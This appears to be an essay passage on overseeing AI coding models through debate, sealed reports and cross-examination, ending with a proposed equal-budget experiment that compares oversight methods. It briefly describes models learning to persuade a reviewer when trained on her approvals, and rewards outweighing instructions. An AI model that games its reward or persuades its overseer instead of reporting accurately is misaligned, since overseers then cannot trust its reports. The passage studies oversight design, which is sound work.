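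A court can't question an expert as he was before he met his colleague, but a reviewer can easily question a model as it was before it interacted with the other model. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in 2019, describes an idea for cross-examining debaters. A reader commenting on Irving and colleagues' proposal suggested a strict version, in which a debater loses if it and an earlier copy of itself answer the same yes-or-no question differently. The reader warned that an opponent could ask something so obscure that even honest copies would disagree. The reviewer should therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a model lied.

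The procedure revealed all four problems, but an invented example can easily be written so that every step succeeds. The procedure could still miss a fault that neither the models nor the reviewer checks for, such as one that appears only when two servers retry the same charge at the same moment.

### How models differ from expert witnesses

Human experts have a reputation to protect and a duty to the court. The reviewer can write a similar duty into a model's instructions, but a reward in training can outweigh instructions, as it did for the critics in Google's debate experiment. For the same reason, nobody should use the reviewer's approvals to train A or B, as that would teach them to persuade her.

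Two human experts have usually had different teachers, read different cases and learned from different mistakes, whereas models from different developers may have learned from much of the same text. Copies of one model are even less independent, and giving them different roles doesn't change what they know. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) examines a panel of three copies of GPT-5.5, which act as a sceptic, an advocate and a specialist, and all receive the same evidence. The panel's rules let the other two copies outvote the sceptic. That rule would be a mistake in the payment review, where one test showing that a customer is charged twice should outweigh any number of approvals.

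Even models with separate training read the same code. If the coding model left a comment saying that an engineer had already tested the retry function, both A and B might believe it. Their agreement would then come from one unsupported comment. For some of the ten sealed reports, the shop could remove all comments from the code and see whether the conclusions change.

These differences are serious, but an overseer can rerun a model, isolate it from other opinions and test it on problems with known answers, and courts can do very little of this with experts. The shop could plant 100 faults in old versions of its program and see which ones each model finds. If both miss mostly the same ones, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The test also gives each model a track record that doesn't depend on its developer's reputation, and shows whether the models are better than the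 reviewer at finding faults. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate did not help when the models lacked this advantage.

The reply has limits. Rerunning a model doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. People plant the kinds of fault they can think of, and models may find those more easily than real ones. The reviewer could also repeat the procedure until both models approve, so the shop should fix the number of runs in advance and keep all the reports. The problem probably gets harder as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite an experiment by Engels and others in which success rates in debate and three other oversight games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

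### An experiment at equal cost

The procedure uses much more computing than asking one model once, so it should have to outperform other oversight methods on the same budget. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual experiments on debate do not generalise to other oversight methods, and propose a common benchmark. A test of the joint-report procedure should likewise give every method the same tasks, models, budget and reviewers.

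The tasks could be several hundred real changes to programs, about half of them with faults that engineers discovered only after release. All of the changes should be more recent than the models' training data. For each one, engineers who know the outcome would write an answer key listing the points that matter. The experimenters would then randomly assign reviewers to one of five methods, with the same time limit and computing budget per change:

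| Method | How it spends the budget | What comparing it with the full procedure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One model works longer and tries more often | Whether a second model helps |
| Independent voting | Both models write more sealed reports, and the majority answer wins | Whether the procedure beats simply counting answers |
| Debate | One model defends its assessment and the other criticises it | Whether the procedure beats an adversarial critic |
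| Sealed reports side by side | As in the full procedure, but without the exchange | Whether conferring helps |
| Full procedure | All six steps | |

The comparison with sealed reports side by side is especially important, because Hao and colleagues found that groups of models gained no more accuracy from discussion than from reconsidering alone. If conferring doesn't help here either, overseers should drop the exchange and spend the money on more tests.

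The experimenters should score agreed and disputed points separately. To label the points, they should collect one common set of sealed reports on every change and use it to mark each point in the answer key as initially agreed, initially disputed or missing from the reports. Labels taken from each method's final report would group the points differently under each method, because conferring moves points from the disputed list to the agreed list. With common labels, the experimenters can count how often reviewers using each method reach the right answer in each group. Recording the reviewer's verdict and confidence after every step, as *AgenticSimLaw* does with its judge model, would show which steps helped.

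Reviewers using the procedure might do better on disputed points but worse on agreed ones, for instance because they become less careful when they see two models agree. The main result should be how often reviewers release a faulty change. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on that rate and on how often they reject a sound change.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers released 20% of faulty changes after independent voting and 12% after the full procedure, the experimenters would need about 330 faulty changes per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At half an hour per change, reviewers would spend 165 hours per method on the faulty changes alone. A weaker model could act as the reviewer in most trials, with people repeating a sample to check whether they reach similar results.
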